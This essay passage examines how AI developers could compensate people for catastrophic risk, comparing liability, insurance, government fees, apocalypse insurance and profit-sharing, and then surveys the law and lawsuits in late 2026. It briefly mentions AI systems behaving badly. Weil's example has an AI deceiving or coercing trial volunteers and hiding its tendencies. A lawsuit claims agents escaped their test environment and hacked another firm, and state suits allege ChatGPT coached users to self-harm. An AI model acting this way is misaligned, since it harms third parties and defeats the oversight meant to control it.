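Whether a company can pay also bears on whether premise 1 is true. For Steel, a shipowner's inability to pay can be a reason to turn his ship away, but the penniless hiker is exempt because her life is in danger. A company that wants to build a more powerful model for commercial reasons cannot appeal to the hiker's exemption. If it can neither pay for the catastrophe it might cause nor compensate people for the risk beforehand, that is a reason to think it is not permitted to go ahead. A company could appeal to the exemption if it were really preventing something worse, but it would need good evidence of that.

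## How compensation for catastrophic AI risk could be paid

If AI companies owe something to the people they endanger, they need a way to pay it. Several writers have proposed ways to charge them for catastrophic risk, but mostly to make them more careful rather than to compensate anyone. A speeding fine, for example, may slow a driver down, but the pedestrians he endangered get none of the money. A public fund for injured pedestrians would compensate them without giving drivers a reason to slow down.

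| Proposal | Who pays whom | When | What people get for a risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer pays the people it harms | After the harm | Nothing |
| Near-miss damages | The developer pays the victims of a smaller accident | After that accident | Nothing, except for those victims |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Insurers pay the people harmed, up to a limit | Premiums before the harm, payments after it | Nothing |
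| Government fees | The developer pays the government | Before it trains a model | Safety research |
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer pays everyone at risk | Before it imposes the risk | Money |
| Sharing the gains | The developer pays the public | When it prospers | Money, if it prospers |

### Strict liability

In the United States, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent to be compensated. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this is hard because courts ask narrow questions about negligence. When a driver runs someone over, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he should have been driving such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to take the same approach to AI, so a developer that carried out the usual tests would probably not be liable, even if it knew that its safeguards were unlikely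 to hold.

He wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they already do to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger. This rule suits justified infringements, because someone who blasts a tunnel may be doing nothing wrong and still has to pay for the windows she breaks. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it protects if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. The objection is stronger when the victims are customers, who pay for a company's liability through its prices, than when they have no dealings with the company.

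Strict liability works badly for catastrophes. A company with $50 billion loses everything whether it does $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue it.

Current insurance does not ensure that compensation for an AI catastrophe could be paid. Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Insurers are also withdrawing coverage. The Information reported in April that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI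 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the law also makes them liable. Without liability, a company has little reason to buy insurance for harm it causes others.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the uninsurable risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. A more cunning system might have hidden its tendencies until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the developer compensate these patients for their injuries and also pay them punitive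 damages, an extra sum based on the catastrophe the developer risked.

He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to one plaintiff is

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. Cₚ is the plaintiff's loss and Cₜ is the total ordinary, compensable loss that the developer could expect to cause, so Cₚ / Cₜ divides N among the plaintiffs in proportion to their injuries. Eₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1, and if they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

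Weil supposes that the system created a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. If we value each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $82 quadrillion, and N is a millionth of that, or $82 billion. If the developer could expect to cause $100 million of ordinary harm, a patient with a $500,000 injury of average relevance would receive her $500,000 plus another $410 million.

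Paying all the punitive damages to one plaintiff makes no sense as compensation. If a life is valued at $10 million, her one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $10, and a farmer in Kenya who faced the same risk would get nothing. But Weil's aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, and that doesn't depend on who gets the money. A legislature could instead send the punitive damages to a fund that pays $10 to everyone the system endangered. Some American states already take a share of punitive awards for public purposes, so there is some precedent for this.

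Weil admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore includes the E terms, which reduce the award for injuries that have little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

His method also needs near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer has to pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost each time. If the developer and its insurers can pay at most $100 billion, the developer can be charged in full for a catastrophe costing up to $100 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $1 trillion. Charging in full for extinction, at $82 quadrillion, would require 820,000 near misses for every extinction.

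The clinical trial meets this condition only because the injuries were almost certain to happen. If the chance of injuries had been one in ten, the developer would have to pay $820 billion when they happened for its expected payment to be $82 billion. Weil defines Cₜ as expected harm, which gives the right result, but then, somewhat inconsistently, suggests that courts estimate it from the harm the system actually did. The developer would then pay only $82 billion, and only one time in ten.

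Cristian Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that courts' estimates of N would vary wildly, and that a company might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

### The nuclear model

Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, would rather copy the law on nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

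In the 1950s, private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and companies did not want to build one if a single accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government promised another $500 million and capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's money with the industry's. Today the operator of a large plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. This comes to roughly $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing above that. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

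People living near two planned nuclear power plants in the Carolinas argued that the liability cap was unconstitutional because it might leave them without full compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1978, partly because it found that a guaranteed fund and a simpler claim were a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit against a company that might be bankrupt. Payouts have never reached the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

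Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for accidents in which AI causes, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. The developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers. The developer would have to carry insurance.

Trout's best argument for the cap is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. With unlimited liability and no insurance, victims of a company worth $50 billion can collect at most $50 billion. With a cap of $200 billion and compulsory insurance up to the cap, they can collect $200 billion. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks raising the cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers less active rather than more careful.

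Compulsory insurance also makes developers pay for a risk they don't believe in. This matters because the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes. The requirement, in Trout's view, should encourage the main developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, and forbid a developer to insure itself through a company it alone owns.

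Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. But a cap is hard to justify even for that purpose. If an accident killed a million people and we valued each life at $10 million, $200 billion would cover 2 percent of the loss. The hiker cannot limit in advance what she will owe for the damage she does when she breaks in. A government might have good reason to set a cap, such as wanting its citizens to have the technology, but the victims would then bear a loss for the public's benefit. By Steel's reasoning about public necessity, the public should pay the rest.

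For risks that nobody can insure, Trout proposes a government programme. Before training a very large model, a developer would pay a fee based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If 30 percent of respondents say the risk is above 1 percent, but respondents predicted on average that only 15 percent would, those who gave that answer earn a good reward. An expert does best by answering honestly, provided she expects most of the others to do so. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

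Trout accepts that a government could not pay anyone after extinction either, so for that risk the fee amounts to a tax. He would spend some of the money on safety research, and the government would add the most to projects that many developers support. If $82 billion of research halved each person's 1 percent risk of death, each would gain the equivalent of $50,000, whereas sharing the same money equally would give them $10. But safety research mainly reduces what developers will owe for later models. It does not compensate people for risks already imposed on them, just as a driver who buys better brakes has not compensated the pedestrians he endangered last week.

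### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has described a scheme called "apocalypse insurance" that would pay the people at risk. An ordinary policy against destroying the world would be cheap for a company to buy, since nobody could ever claim on it, so the scheme would have to pay everyone in advance.

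Soares argues from libertarian premises that someone who gambles with your life, keeps the winnings and can't cover your loss is in effect stealing from you, unless they pay you enough to offset the risk. If the risk is small and the gain large, the payment can leave both of you better off. Soares suggests that a strict libertarian might even charge for the tiny risk that a plane will crash on her house.

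The price depends on several assumptions. Suppose a developer imposes a 1 percent risk of death on all 8.2 billion people, each life counts as $10 million, the price of a risk is proportional to its size, and nobody benefits from the technology. The developer then owes each person

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000,

or $820 trillion altogether. That is about seven years of the whole world's output. If the developer had $100 billion and shared it equally, each person would get about $12, enough to pay for a risk of roughly one in a million.

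So no company could pay cash for a 1 percent risk, and a loan would not help, because nobody has that much to lend. The risks a very rich company could pay for are thousands of times smaller than those some of the companies' own leaders talk about. A developer therefore cannot defend a 1 percent risk by saying that it will pay everyone a fair price in cash. This does not prove that imposing the risk is wrong, since the hiker who can never pay may still save her life.

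Compensation of $100,000 for a 1 percent risk of death is probably too low, because it is based on figures like $10 million per life, which come from choices about small risks. A worker who takes a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death for another $1,000 a year may well refuse a 1 percent risk for $100,000. But the estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI, which makes it too high for anyone who would gain a great deal from them.

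People also disagree about the probability of extinction, which can't be estimated from past cases the way the probability of a plane crash can. Suppose nine experts put the risk at one in a million and the tenth puts it at 10 percent. The developer would owe each person about $100,000 if compensation were based on the average estimate, which is about 1 percent, but only $10 if it were based on the median, which is one in a million. Trout's survey might get all ten to answer honestly, but someone would still have to decide how to combine their answers.

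Valuing every life at $10 million is also controversial. Poorer people accept less money for the same risk, so economists usually find a lower figure in poorer countries. If the figure were $200,000 in Malawi, the developer would owe each person there $2,000 for a 1 percent risk of death, compared with $100,000 in the United States. This would greatly reduce the total bill, but the developer would pay the least to people who probably have the least to gain from its products. A Malawian would accept less because he needs money more, but his right to his life is just as strong. Equal payments therefore seem fairer, even though the same sum is worth more to him than to an American.

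Extinction would also prevent all future people from being born. Soares thinks the premium should reflect the value of this whole future, but leaves open whether and how to charge for future people. Nobody can pay people who never exist, and it is doubtful that they have rights to infringe. The loss of their lives may be the best reason not to take the risk and still add nothing to what the developer owes. But people born after a disaster that humanity survives could be much worse off than they would have been, and only money set aside beforehand could compensate them.

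Soares does not expect anyone to adopt his scheme. He uses it to show that even a committed believer in free markets can object to what the companies are doing. He advocates an international halt that states would enforce.

He would let developers pay partly with a share of the value they create. The share would be worthless if AI killed everyone, but people could not spend cash in that case either. A payment that arrives only if things go well can still make up for the risk if it is slightly larger than a guaranteed one. For a 1 percent risk, each person would need about $101,000 instead of $100,000, because she has a 99 percent chance of receiving it.

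### Sharing the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world's output. The promise costs a company little today because the company is unlikely ever to make such profits.

Suppose the world's output is $120 trillion a year, and a company promises to give away 20 percent of its annual profits above 1 percent of that output, or $1.2 trillion. If it made $5 trillion in a year, it would give away $760 billion, or about $93 per person. This would be by far the largest corporate gift in history, but at that rate, compensating people for a 1 percent risk would take more than a thousand years.

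Other proposals would start paying sooner. In 2021 Altman suggested that large American companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for every adult citizen. In 2025 Amodei suggested that perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue should go to the government for redistribution. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. Three percent of that is about $490 million, or $1.40 for each American and six cents if shared among everyone at risk. A promise to share profits would have yielded nothing, because Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, even though it took in more cash than it spent.

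All of these schemes tie the payment to the company's success rather than to the danger it creates. A careful company that prospered would pay a great deal, while a reckless one that went bankrupt would pay nothing. The enrichment account has the same problem in the case of the ship that sank after damaging the dock. National funds also exclude most of the people at risk.

Another danger is counting the same money twice. People also argue for sharing the gains from AI because it may take people's jobs or because developers trained it on everyone's writing. If the public is already entitled to a share for one of these reasons, that share can't also compensate the public for the risk.

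### The law in late 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that makes AI developers pay people just for endangering them. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused the harm, but claimants would still have had to show fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products even if no one proves fault, but not people who were only endangered.

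In the United States, a 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. The penalties go to the state. A bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025 would let people sue developers under federal law for injuries caused by defective AI systems.

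This autumn's debate in Washington has been more about stopping dangerous models than about compensating people for the harm they cause. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares a draft bill circulated by Anthropic with the stronger FRONTIER Act and argues that Anthropic's version might make it harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

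State governments have also sued. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a suit in which Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

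On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The nonprofits see this as a reason to stop development, whereas Trout would address it with a government programme.

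The nonprofits do not ask for compensation, but they may still think the companies owe it, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money or property, but not damages. They also complain that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment and hacked another company's online platform. That company could more easily sue for money, since it can point to an actual intrusion. A court that followed Weil would also have to decide how great a risk of extinction the incident revealed. The extra damages would be about $82 million if the risk was one in a billion, and about $82 trillion if it was one in a thousand.

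The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and judges have sometimes let a nuisance continue if its owner pays damages. In 1970 New York's highest court let a cement plant that was covering its neighbours in dust stay open, on condition that the owner pay them $185,000 for the permanent damage to their land. A judge who believed that AI imposed a 1 percent risk of death on everyone could not let the companies continue on the same terms, because none of them could afford the damages.
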